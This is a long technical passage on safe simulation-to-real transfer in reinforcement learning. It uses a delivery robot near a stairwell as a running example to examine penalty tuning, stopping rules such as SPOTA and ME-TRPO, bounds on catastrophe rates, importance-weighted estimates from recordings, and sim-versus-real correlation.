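Lowering λ until violations appear works when a violation is a joint bending too far. The delivery robot's owners can't wait for it to start falling down the stairs, and at 1 fall in 1,000 episodes they would need thousands of real episodes to notice. They also can't reuse a value from another task. In a pole-balancing task, λ = 0.6 kept the cost within budget under every change the researchers tried, while on the real car the smallest non-zero value they tried was 45, which was enough.

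The owners can instead choose λ using simulators that they keep out of training:

1. Build several simulators with effects that are missing from the training ones, such as wet floors, a weak battery or a flexible wheel mount.
2. Train policies with a range of λ values.
3. For each policy, compare the penalised cost in the training simulators with the fall rate in the held-out ones.
4. Choose a λ for which the penalised cost is higher in every case, with some margin.
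5. Check the choice in new simulators, because the earlier ones influenced it.

The researchers made a similar comparison for their six tasks. In each, the total penalty was larger than the gap between training and test costs, though only slightly for the walking humanoid. They also varied n, the number of simulators that SPiDR compares at each step. On three tasks, using eight or more simulators kept the cost within budget, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

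### A bound on the chance of any violation

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) bounds the probability of any violation during an episode, which is closer to a catastrophe rate than SPiDR's average cost. "Zero-shot" means the policy gets no training in the full system before deployment. In a cascade system, one part affects another but not the reverse. For example, a quadrotor's tilt determines how it moves through the air, but its position doesn't affect its tilt.

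They train the policy in a simple model where the quadrotor instantly reaches any tilt the policy requests. In the full system, a separate controller tries to produce that tilt. If the policy's chance of a violation in the simple model is at most δ, its chance of staying safe in the full system is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + bD)}{1 - r}$$

Here e₀ is the initial gap between requested and actual tilt, and D is a limit on the total expected change in the requests. At each step, at most a fraction r of the previous gap remains, and a change in the request adds at most b times its size to the gap. L measures how strongly a tilt error alters the probabilities of the next position and speed. The researchers suggest training with a stricter δ to make up for the last term. If that term were 0.0004, the delivery robot's owners would need a δ of 0.0006 to stay within 0.001.

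However, the last term can be very large for a precise robot. If the delivery robot's position after each half-second step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a speed error of 1 centimetre per second shifts its average position by half a centimetre. This gives a total variation distance of about 0.2. An initial error of that size would be 200 times the tolerated rate.

The test used a simulated quadrotor that had to stay on one side of a boundary, with 100 starting points for each controller setting. Violations occurred only with slow, poorly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. This supports the general claim that better tracking preserves safety, but it doesn't test the size of the bound. The paper's equations have no noise term, and without noise even a tiny tilt error raises the total variation distance to 1, so no finite L exists. The theorem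 also requires a limit on the total cost per episode, but training limited the average cost per step. Finally, 100 episodes without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 3%.

### Errors that every model shares

All these methods can miss an error that every model contains. Suppose the recorded data include 50 crossings of the wet tile and no falls. Every network would learn from the same safe crossings and could confidently predict another. The networks would disagree little, the crossing would count as known, and the dangerous policy would pass again. Training each network on a different random sample of the data wouldn't help, because none of the samples could contain a fall.

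A count of crossings is a better test in this case. The owners could treat the tile as unknown until they have 5,990 clean crossings, enough to limit the error there to half the tolerated rate. Fifty would be far too few, even if the networks agreed closely. But someone has to decide which crossings are similar enough to count together, and wet and dry ones may look the same in the data.

Randomised simulators can share errors for a different reason. The same engineers usually build them all, so if nobody thinks to include a mopped floor, it will be missing from every simulator.

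### When caution leaves no usable policy

A robot that never leaves its charging station is safe in almost any model. Zubia and colleagues make the same point about a policy that does nothing, and they gave their agents a bonus for moving around to discourage it. They also warn that if δ is too large, there may be no policy that is safe in every environment within that range. One can then search for the largest δ that still allows a safe policy, but the owners would have to argue that the building lies within this smaller range.

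False alarms add up quickly over a long episode. If the detector wrongly labels 1 step in 1,000 as unknown, independently of the others, a 200-step episode has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Every ordinary route would then have an estimated catastrophe rate of about 0.18, even if it never went near the stairwell. To keep that estimate below 0.001, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 5 steps in a million.

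The owners can reduce this problem by counting unknown steps as falls only near the stairwell. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers about half a metre per step, so a skid at the far end of the corridor can't take it over the edge in one step. When an unknown step happens that far away, the model should continue the episode from the worst position the robot could plausibly have reached.

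Lack of data also limits what caution can achieve. Kidambi and colleagues trained their simulated robots on recordings of either a partly trained policy or random actions. The hopping robot scored 3,642 with the first kind of recording and 2,354 with the second, while a four-legged robot scored 3,663 and 1,001. They also proved that in the worst case, no algorithm that learns only from recorded data can avoid a loss of roughly this kind when the data leave out places the best policy needs to visit. If every route to the parcels passes through poorly recorded floor near the stairwell, the owners can't fix that by adjusting λ, and need more data from there, a barrier across the stairs, or a different route.

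## Rules for stopping training on simulated evidence alone

Training in a pessimistic model gives the delivery robot's owners a more cautious estimate of its fall rate, but they still need to know when to stop. Waiting for the average score to level off is not enough, because training inflates that score by favouring policies that suit the specific simulators used.

Researchers have proposed several more careful rules. Some use recordings from the real environment, but none needs a trial run of the new policy there. Most measure reward, and none sets a limit on catastrophes, so the owners would have to add one.

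### Comparing a policy with newly trained ones

Muratore and colleagues, who analysed this inflation, also designed a stopping rule to limit it. Their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates how much score the current policy gives up compared with the best possible one. They call this shortfall the optimality gap:

$$G(\theta_c) = \max_{\theta} J(\theta) - J(\theta_c)$$

Here θ_c is the candidate policy, and J is the expected score over every version of the simulator that the engineers might draw. There are infinitely many versions, so SPOTA estimates the gap from samples:

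1. Draw a set of simulators with random physical parameters and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a new set of simulators and train a copy of the candidate further on those alone. The result is a reference policy. Repeat this with new simulators to get several reference policies.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators that the reference policy trained on, using the same start states and random noise for both. In each simulator, subtract the candidate's average score from the reference policy's.
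4. If a difference is negative, try the other reference policies in that simulator. If none of them beats the candidate, count the difference as zero.
5. Draw a random sample of the same size from these differences, allowing repeats, and take its mean. Do this 1,000 times. This method is called the bootstrap.
6. Compute an upper bound on the gap. If it is at or below a threshold β, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with more simulators.

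The upper bound, at about 95% confidence, is

$$U = 2\bar{G} - Q_{0.05}$$

where Ḡ is the mean of the original differences and Q₀.₀₅ is the value that 5% of the resampled means fall below. If Ḡ is 40 points and Q₀.₀₅ is 33, the bound is 47.

The comparison favours the reference policies by design, because they trained on the simulators used in the test and the candidate didn't. If each reference policy is optimal for its simulators, the average difference tends to overestimate the gap.

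Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult that fires a person straight up, on either Mars or Venus. The person doesn't know which planet it is and can only choose how far to stretch the spring, θ, with the aim of flying as low as possible. The height is

$$h = \frac{k(\theta - x)^2}{2mg}$$

where k is the spring's stiffness, x its initial extension, m the mass and g the planet's gravity. Venus comes up 70% of the time. With 30 random draws of the planet, the best setting for those draws promised an average flight 0.91 metres lower than any setting can really achieve. A slightly imperfect candidate sent the person 4.23 metres higher than the best possible setting would, and the estimated gap was 4.97 metres. The estimate was too high on average over 100 repetitions, but not in every one.

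The example also shows that an average can hide dangerous outcomes. With the paper's values for the two planets, the best setting gives an average height of about 30 metres, but the height is 11 metres on Venus and 75 metres on Mars. If any flight above 50 metres were fatal, this policy would kill the person 30% of the time, even though its optimality gap would be zero.

### SPOTA on two real machines

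The researchers tested SPOTA on two small laboratory machines. The ball-balancer tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The researchers set β to 50 points for the ball-balancer and 60 for the cart-pole. A simulated episode could earn at most 2,000 points on the ball-balancer and 2,500 on the cart-pole, before discounting for delay. Training ended with upper bounds of 46.42 for the ball-balancer and 55.14 for the cart-pole.

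Each policy then had 40 trials on the real ball-balancer, five from each of eight starting positions, and 10 on the real cart-pole. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameters had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real systems they failed in all but two ball-balancer trials and in every cart-pole trial. Policies trained with domain randomisation transferred in most cases.

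This is good evidence for domain randomisation but weak evidence for the stopping rule. Some of the domain-randomised policies came from EPOpt, which concentrates on the lowest-scoring simulated runs and doesn't use SPOTA's rule. Testing the rule itself would have required comparing policies that it rejected with policies that it accepted.

SPOTA also requires a lot of computation. The researchers trained 20 reference policies for every candidate, and only a fifth of the simulated experience went into training the candidate. They concede that training the candidate on all of it would probably have produced a more robust policy, but would have left none for estimating the gap.

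### What a small optimality gap can miss

SPOTA assumes that the range of simulators covers the real environment, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this. They suspected that the cart-pole's poorer results came from wear on a plastic gear wheel, which their simulator did not model. If every simulated floor is dry, the delivery robot's candidate and reference policies will probably all take the short cut over the wet tile. The gap will then be small, so training will stop with a policy that falls once in 100 real episodes.

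The estimate also depends on how good the reference policies are. Reinforcement learning often settles on a policy that small changes can't improve, even though a very different one would do better. The reference policies start as copies of the candidate, so they may settle on a similar policy. A small gap could then mean either that the candidate is excellent or that the reference policies are equally poor.

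Even a correct estimate of the optimality gap bounds only the lost reward, so catastrophes can still be too frequent. Suppose the robot's brakes are so weak that it falls at least once in 100 episodes under every policy it can learn. The best of these policies has no optimality gap, but its fall rate is at least ten times the tolerated rate.

The owners could try to fix this by scoring each fall as −1 and everything else as 0. The gap would then be the difference between the candidate's fall rate and the lowest achievable one, so they would still need to know the lowest rate. The bootstrap is also unsuitable for failures too rare to appear in the sample. If no test episode contains a fall, every difference is zero, so every resampled mean and the upper bound are zero too, whether there were 100 episodes or a million. By contrast, the binomial bound after 100 episodes without a fall is about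 3%. SPOTA also uses the same confidence level in every round, so repeated testing raises the chance of stopping by luck.

### Thresholds and plateaus

A less demanding approach is to track one number during training and stop when it is good enough or has levelled off. In *Learning Switching Criteria for Sim2Real Transfer of Robotic Fabric Manipulation Policies*, Sharma, Novoseller and colleagues (2022) tried this with a robot arm that smooths crumpled cloth. They used imitation learning, so the policy learned to copy demonstrations instead of maximising a reward. The demonstrations came from a program that could read the exact state of the simulated cloth. Training ran for at most 200 iterations, each adding 10 demonstrations.

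After each iteration, the researchers measured two things:

- Reward was the policy's average score over five simulated episodes.
- Ensemble disagreement was the variance among the actions that five separately trained policies chose in 200 demonstration episodes kept out of training.

Pairing each of the two measures with two stopping tests gives four rules. A threshold test stops training when the smoothed measure reaches a preset value. A plateau test stops it when the slope of the smoothed curve has stayed close to zero for long enough. The plateau test counts flat iterations both in a row and in total, so that one noisy iteration doesn't restart the whole wait.

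| Rule | Stopped at iteration | Cloth coverage on the real robot | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, threshold | 171 | 87.5% | 5.1 |
| Reward, plateau | 153 | 86.8% | 3.7 |
| Disagreement, threshold | 111 | 93.7% | 0.4 |
| Disagreement, plateau | 117 | 87.2% | 3.2 |
| No early stop | 200 | 88.0% | 4.8 |

The cloth covered about 50% of its full area at the start, so all five policies worked. Stopping early saved 15% to 45% of the iterations with no clear loss of quality.

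The table can't show which rule is best, because each figure comes from only four real episodes. The policies from iterations 111 and 117 had almost the same training, yet their coverage differed by 6.5 points, nearly the gap between the best and worst results in the table. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that training noise may explain some of the differences. They also suggest that the reward may keep rising because the policy is fitting details of the simulator. That is plausible, but the policy from iteration 200 did about as well on the real robot as most of the others.

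These rules also require some training past the stopping point before they can save any training. Sharma and colleagues set the reward threshold from simulated data in which the reward had already levelled off, so the threshold saves training only in later runs.

For the delivery robot, low disagreement would show that training has converged, but the policies could have converged on something dangerous. Five policies trained in the same dry building could all cross the wet tile. The reward measure could miss rare falls. Five episodes are enough to see whether a cloth is getting smoother, but a robot that falls in 10% of episodes would complete all five without a fall 59% of the time.

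### Checking progress across several learned models

A learned model's errors can make its predicted score useless for deciding when to stop training. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated swimming robot in a single learned model. During a round of training, the predicted score rose while the true score fell. A rule that stops training when the predicted score levels off would have let training continue.

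Their algorithm, ME-TRPO, fits K networks to the same data and trains the policy in all of them, choosing a network at random to predict each step. After every five policy updates, it compares the new policy with the old one in each network and calculates the share in which the new policy scores higher:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{\eta}(\theta_{\text{new}};\phi_k) > \hat{\eta}(\theta_{\text{old}};\phi_k)\right]$$

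Here η̂(θ; φ_k) is the score of policy θ in network k, and the term in brackets is 1 if the new policy is better and 0 otherwise. Training continues while the new policy is better in more than 70% of the networks, which means at least four out of five. It stops once the policy has failed this test for 25 updates.

Kurutach and colleagues compared this rule with stopping after a fixed number of updates, using a single network to judge progress, and using the policy's true score. The fixed number worked well if they happened to pick the right one. The true score was not the best choice because it stopped training too cautiously, so the policy explored too little and collected data that produced a poor model.

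That result makes sense only because ME-TRPO, after stopping, runs the policy in the "real" environment (a physics simulator in these experiments) to collect data for the next round. Each stop is therefore also a transfer, and surprising behaviour is useful because it exposes the model's errors. The delivery robot's owners could use the same test to end a round of training, but they shouldn't send the resulting policy past the stairwell to find those errors.

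The test also measures only improvement, so training can stop before the policy is good enough. If a robot's fall rate drops from 90 to 80 per 1,000 episodes and then levels off, training can stop even if 80 is too many.

### Checking the simulators against recordings

Training can change the range of simulators as well as the policy. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block and a Rubik's cube using automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of physical parameters as the policy gets better. Widening can go on indefinitely, so engineers need to know when the range is wide enough.

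Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, proposed a "transfer metric" for this. They trained a second network in the same simulators as the policy to predict how the state changes after each action. They then tested its predictions on about 500 recordings from the real hand. The metric is the average of

$$-\log f(\Delta s_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

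where f is the probability that the network gave to the change that really happened. A lower value is better. If the simulators resemble the real hand closely enough, a network trained in them should predict the recordings well. The recordings can come from an older or weaker policy, so the candidate doesn't have to touch the hardware.

The researchers chose versions of the policy from three training runs and tested each in 20 episodes on the real hand.

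| Run | Days of training | Transfer metric | Average successful rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 58.6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 58.8 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

In each run, the range of simulators kept widening between the last two versions, but the metric changed little in the first two runs and got worse in the third. Performance on the real hand showed the same pattern. The drop in the third run is weak evidence, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 43% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the metric an effective criterion for stopping the randomisation, but they demonstrated it on versions they had picked and didn't use it to end a training run.

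The trend in the score within a run seems more informative than the score. Two policies trained with the same algorithm both scored 59.4, but the one from the first run averaged 3.95 rotations and the other, an older policy, averaged 30.7. Part of that difference may come from the hand. When the researchers deployed one Rubik's cube policy eight times, on hands in varying condition, its average ranged from 4.3 to 20.3 rotations. Still, a fixed threshold chosen on one project would be risky on another.

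Rare dangers also have little effect on an average over all recorded steps. Suppose the delivery robot slips on the wet tile once every 100 recorded episodes (20,000 steps), and the network gives each slip a probability of one in a million. Each slip then adds 13.8 to the total, which raises the average by only 0.0007. If the recordings contain no slips, the average doesn't change.

### Choosing a version after the score has levelled off

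A plateau in reward can last for thousands of updates, and the policy keeps changing during it. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) trained a humanoid robot to walk in simulation for 20,000 iterations. In one run, the reward peaked at about iteration 3,000, dipped, recovered and then stayed within a narrow band. They note that engineers usually choose a version of the policy from such a plateau by trying several on the real robot.

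Khor and Weng tested 13 versions on the real robot as it stepped in place, ranked them by score, and used rank correlation to check how well simulated measures predicted the ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The training reward had a negative correlation with the real ranking. The correlation was below 0.25 for both a separate simulator set up to match the test and another test in which a trained attacker pushed the robot.

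Khor and Weng estimate the worst plausible result by giving more weight to the bad states recorded in simulation, up to a limit k on how far the weights can move from the original distribution. The resulting score correlated with the real ranking at up to 0.55. In a smaller test with five versions on uneven ground, the method raised the correlation for one measure of stability from −0.3 to as much as 0.9. But the best k was clear only after the real tests, and Khor and Weng say it is hard to choose in advance.

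They also offer a proof that the worst-case score ranks policies at least as well as the ordinary one, but it has a gap. They show that one upper limit on the error is smaller than another and conclude that the error itself must be smaller, which doesn't follow. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

The paper notes that the measure can be the probability of failure instead of reward. If the simulated fall rate is p, the limit on the weights allows a worst-case rate of

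$$p_{\text{worst}} = p + \sqrt{k\,p\,(1-p)}$$

With k = 2.5, the value that gave the correlation of 0.55, a fall rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 5 in 100. A rate of zero stays at zero, because reweighting cannot add a fall that did not happen in simulation. The method would therefore reject almost any policy with a recorded fall and approve any policy without one, however short the test.

### How the rules compare

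| Rule | Evidence | Main cost | Main assumption | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOTA | Scores of the candidate and reference policies in new simulators | 20 extra policies per round | The simulators cover reality, and the reference policies are close to the best possible | Dangers that the candidate and reference policies share |
| Simulated reward | A few simulated episodes per check | Very low | A higher simulated score means a better real one | Model exploitation and rare failures |
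| Policy disagreement | Actions in recorded situations | Several policies instead of one | Agreement means that training has finished | Policies that agree on a dangerous action |
| ME-TRPO's test | Scores in several learned models | Several networks and repeated test runs | The networks make different errors | Errors common to every network |
| Transfer metric | Predictions tested on real recordings | One extra network and about 500 recordings | Good predictions go with good performance | Events that are rare in the recordings or missing from them |
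| Worst-case ranking | States from long simulated tests | Thorough testing of every version | The chosen k suits the real environment | Failures that never occur in simulation |

For the delivery robot, SPOTA gives the most useful information about whether more training could raise the score, but a plateau test takes far less computation. The transfer metric is the only rule in the table that could reveal that the simulators are becoming less like the real building. None of the rules has been tested in enough real trials to show that it picks safer policies.

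Adding a second simulator may not catch the failures that the first one misses. *SimVerity* (2026) compared the verdicts of two simulators with the results of physical deployments. The verdicts matched whenever both simulators produced one, and both simulators missed the same physical failures. Requiring approval from both lowered the rate of false approvals by 1.25 percentage points, but only because one of them often produced no verdict.

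A second simulator can expose a fragile policy. In *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a fine-tuned robot policy succeeded in 97.65% of trials in one simulator but failed all 68 scenarios in another. Six other learned policies also failed every scenario, so a mismatch in the set-up may partly explain the result. A failure in a second simulator gives the owners something to investigate, but they learn less from a pass because both simulators may leave out the same real-world condition, such as a wet floor.

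### Adding a limit on the catastrophe rate

None of these rules ends training when the model rate falls below a stated limit, and there may be no published rule that does. Possible exceptions are some formal verification methods that alternate between training a policy and trying to prove a limit on its chance of failure, but they generally need an exact mathematical description of the environment.

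The gap may partly reflect what researchers usually measure. Aljalbout and colleagues list success rate, total reward and task-specific measures as the common ways to judge a transfer. Some deployment tests do set failure limits. Kim requires zero collisions in simulation, a grasp success rate of at least 92%, a drop rate of at most 3%, and limits on speed and missed grasps. But even if the 68 scenarios were a random sample, zero collisions in them would rule out only collision rates above about 4%. Tangri and Calliess come closer, with a test that approves a policy only if an upper confidence bound on its real cost is below a fixed limit. However, their test is a rule for transfer, and it uses real recordings of a policy already in service.

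The delivery robot's owners can build their own stopping rule from a catastrophe limit and a plateau test. The limit determines whether a version is safe enough in the model, and the test determines whether more training is likely to help.

| | Still improving | Levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| **A version has passed the limit** | Save it and continue if a better policy is worth the cost | Stop and apply the transfer rule to the saved version |
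| **No version has passed** | Continue | Stop and change the model, the reward or the robot's speed limits |

Both cases in the right-hand column would count as successes under a plateau test alone. With only a catastrophe limit, training would continue indefinitely on a hopeless policy, which would have more time to exploit the model and more chances to meet the limit by luck.

The owners should measure the catastrophe rate on frozen copies of the policy, not on the policy as it learns. In *BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to follow recorded movements, the training policy acts with added noise in randomised conditions, so it fails in different places from the smoothed policy meant for deployment. From iteration 1,000, the training program therefore ran the deployment policy in a separate simulator every 125 iterations and counted its failures. It used the counts to choose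 which movements to practise, but the same schedule would suit a stopping rule.

For the delivery robot, the rule could work as follows:

1. Reserve half of the tolerated rate for model error, which leaves a limit of 0.0005 in the pessimistic model.
2. Freeze a copy of the policy at regular intervals and run 1,000 screening episodes. A policy that falls once in 100 episodes has almost no chance of completing them without a fall.
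3. If the screening is clean, run a full test on new episodes. Allow at most five full tests, each with a 1% chance of passing a policy over the limit, so that the total chance of error is at most 5%. Each test then needs 9,209 episodes without a fall.
4. Save every version that passes.
5. Stop when performance has levelled off, or when the five tests or the computing budget run out.

The owners should run the plateau test in simulators that they don't use for training. If the score keeps rising in the training simulators but not in the others, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the training simulators. The owners should track near misses as well as deliveries, because a robot may still be learning to brake earlier after its delivery rate has stopped improving. Falls are too rare for a quick plateau test. Distinguishing a fall rate of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000 by even two standard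 errors takes about 12,000 episodes per version.

Suppose the owners define a plateau as three versions in a row that each gain no more than 1 delivery per 100 episodes, with no drop in near misses. A training run might go like this:

| Version | Deliveries per 100 episodes | Falls in screening | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 23 | Not run |
| 2 | 78 | 4 | Not run |
| 3 | 90 | 0 | 6 falls, failed |
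| 4 | 91 | 0 | No falls, passed |
| 5 | 91 | 1 | Not run |
| 6 | 91 | 2 | Not run |

Training stops at version 6, and the owners take version 4 forward. If several versions had passed, they could have chosen the one with the most deliveries, because the 5% limit covers all five tests together.

The full test is so strict that a policy that falls once in 10,000 simulated episodes would pass only 40% of the time, so the owners may prefer longer tests that allow a few falls. They also have to set the number of tests, the limit and the definition of a plateau before training starts.

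## Checking the model against real data before transfer

Version 4 of the delivery robot's policy has passed its catastrophe test in the model. Before the robot uses this policy in the building, the owners can compare the model with what has already happened there. Suppose the robot has been carrying parcels there under an older policy, with a temporary barrier blocking the stairs, and a recording counts as a fall if the robot hit the barrier. The owners should set aside some of these recordings before anyone fits or tunes the model, because a model will usually match the data used to adjust it.

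### Replaying recorded drives

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a simple check called offline replay error. The owners start the simulator in the same state as a recorded drive, feed it the recorded actions, and measure how far the simulated robot strays from the real one:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2$$

Here T is the number of steps in the recording. A high error is a strong sign that the simulator is wrong, but a low error is weaker evidence that it is right, because the recordings cover only some places and actions.

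A model's error can grow with the number of steps it predicts. Suppose the real robot brakes from 1 metre per second on a wet floor, and the simulator treats the floor as dry. After one half-second step, the simulated robot is about 9 centimetres behind the real one. After eight steps, the real robot has travelled 2 metres, while the simulated one has stopped after half a metre. The error is now 1.5 metres, easily large enough to determine whether the robot falls.

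Because the robot rarely brakes on a wet floor, an average over all the recordings would hide this error, as it would in the transfer metric. The owners should extract every stretch in which the robot brakes near the stairwell, replay each one to the end, and report the results separately for each type of floor. They should also record whether the simulator makes the robot stop too early or too late, because stopping too late is only inconvenient, while stopping too early hides falls.

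Replaying a whole episode in the simulator can exaggerate the model's error. If the simulated robot is 1 centimetre per second too slow, it ends a 200-step episode a metre from where it should be, perhaps inside a wall. A policy that could detect the wall would have corrected its course, but a replay only repeats the recorded actions. Eight steps is a better length for testing the brakes, and longer stretches are better for testing navigation.

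A simulator's accuracy in one kind of movement is weak evidence of its accuracy in another. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison of five physics engines with motion-capture recordings of a real robot. The engines modelled the robot's own movement accurately but did worse when the robot interacted dynamically with objects. The delivery robot's simulator could likewise reproduce every drive down the corridor but mispredict what happens when a wheel clips the top stair.

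If the recordings contain no braking on wet floors, the owners can mop a stretch of corridor far from the stairs and have the older policy, or a person with a remote control, brake on it. This would show the main effect of wet tile without using the new policy.

### Weighting recordings of another policy

Recordings can also provide an estimate of the new policy's catastrophe rate without the model. This again uses importance sampling, but the weights now correct for a difference in policy rather than in start states.

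The probability of an episode is the probability of its start state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability of choosing the action and the building's probability of producing the next state. Both policies face the same building, so when we divide the new policy's probability by the old one's, everything cancels except the action probabilities. Each recorded episode i therefore gets the weight

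$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the estimated catastrophe rate is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, c_i$$

where c_i is 1 if episode i ended in a fall and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the old policy takes the short cut over the wet tile in 10% of episodes and the new policy takes it in 50%. The policies otherwise behave identically, and falls happen only on the tile. A recorded episode with the short cut has weight 0.5/0.1, or 5, and any other episode has weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If 1,000 recorded episodes contain one fall, the estimated fall rate for the new policy is 5/1,000. This estimate is correct if 1% of crossings end in a fall. It is five times the tolerated rate, even though the old policy fell only once in 1,000 episodes.

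In the example, the policies differ in only one decision. Policies that differ slightly at every step are much harder to compare, because the product of 200 weights can again be enormous, and one episode with such a weight can then determine the whole estimate.

The method also needs the old policy's action probabilities. A program can save them as it runs, but if the old policy was a human driver, the owners would have to estimate them.

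### A high-confidence test against the existing policy

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use this estimator to decide whether a new policy may replace an existing one. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Record episodes with the existing policy, including the probability of each action, and split them into a training set and a test set.
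2. Improve the policy using the training set, either directly or by practising in a model learned from it.
3. Estimate the new policy's expected safety cost from the test set, and compute an upper confidence bound.
4. Release the new policy if the bound is no higher than a threshold. The threshold can be a fixed limit or an estimate of the existing policy's cost.
5. Otherwise continue training, and keep the existing policy if no candidate passes.

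If x̄ is the mean of the n weighted costs, σ is their standard deviation, and t is the appropriate value from Student's t-distribution, the bound is

$$\bar{x} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\, t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$$

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With k safety requirements, each one gets a share δ/k.

When the agent violates a requirement, the episode ends with a cost of 1, so the expected cost is close to a catastrophe rate. But Berducci and Grosu discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a fall at step 200 would count as only 0.13 of a fall. The robot's owners should therefore switch discounting off.

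The researchers tested the version without a learned model on a simulated cart that balances a pole for 200 steps. With a well-chosen learning rate, both their method and ordinary training reduced violations, but ordinary training did so faster. With a learning rate ten times higher, the cost fluctuated widely under ordinary training, while their method kept reducing it. Each result came from five runs that started with a random policy, so the recordings contained many violations.

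Rare catastrophes break the test. The bound assumes that the mean of the weighted costs is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample with many violations. As with SPOTA's bootstrap, if no recording contains a fall, the upper bound is zero however many recordings there are. For the 1,000 recordings above, the possible results include:

| Falls in the recordings | Chance of this result | Estimated rate for the new policy | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
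|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 5 in 1,000 | 13 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 18% | 10 in 1,000 | 22 in 1,000 |

The new policy's true fall rate is 5 in 1,000. It should pass a test with a limit of 1 in 1,000 at most 5% of the time, but it passes this one whenever the recordings contain no falls, which happens 37% of the time.

A cruder bound avoids the problem. If no weight can exceed 5, the new policy's rate is at most five times the old policy's. After a thousand clean recordings, the owners can be 95% confident that the old rate is below about 0.3%, and so that the new rate is below about 1.5%. To lower this bound to 0.1%, they would need about 15,000 clean recordings, or two years of deliveries.

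The proof corrects for testing several safety requirements, but not for testing several candidates on the same recordings. The owners would have to divide the allowed chance of error among the candidates, as with repeated tests in the model.

### Actions missing from the recordings

Weighting the recordings cannot show what happens after an action that the old policy never took. If the old policy always avoided the short cut and the new one takes it half the time, the recordings cover only the other half of the new policy's behaviour, and the estimator treats every short cut as safe.

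If the recordings cover everything the new policy might do, the weights average 1 over many episodes, as in the earlier example, where 100 short cuts have weight 5 and 900 other episodes have weight 0.56. If the old policy had never taken the short cut, every weight would be 0.5, a sign that half of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the recordings. An average close to 1 is less informative, because the recordings could still lack behaviour that is rare but deadly.

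The old policy could choose the short cut more often to fill the gap, but that would mean crossing the tile more often. If the owners can't accept the extra crossings, they have to rely on the model for the short cut, and on tests of how good the model is there.

### Comparing the model with reality across older policies

If the owners have several older policies with real results, they can run all of them in the model and see whether the results agree. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed measuring this with the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. For policies with model scores x_i and real scores y_i, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

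$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Unlike a rank correlation, it reaches 1 only if the real scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the model scores.

Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory in 3D, built a copy of it in a popular navigation simulator, and tested nine navigation policies in both. A wheeled robot had 200 steps to stop within 20 centimetres of a goal. With the settings from a 2019 simulation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. When the researchers ranked the policies by a score that also rewarded short routes, 9 of the 36 pairs were in the opposite order on the real robot.

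Much of the gap came from model exploitation. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas the real robot stopped. Policies learned to use the sliding to cut corners through space that no robot could enter. Changing a few simulator settings raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and reduced the reversed pairs to five. The researchers chose these settings to raise the correlation, so a fair test of the tuned simulator would need new policies.

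How closely a simulation matches the real task can matter more than its general quality. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared real robot results with two sets of simulated ones. Results from a general collection of simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.475 with the real results, so policies that did better in those simulations tended to do worse on the robots. Results from simulations designed to match the real tasks had a correlation of 0.895.

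### Good rankings with wrong catastrophe rates

A high correlation between simulated and real fall rates helps the owners choose between policies, but it doesn't show whether the chosen policy meets their limit. Suppose three older policies fall 1, 5 and 20 times per 1,000 episodes in the model. In the building, each also crosses the wet tile once per episode, which raises their rates to about 11, 15 and 30. The correlation between the two sets of rates is 1, but the best policy falls about 11 times as often as the model predicts.

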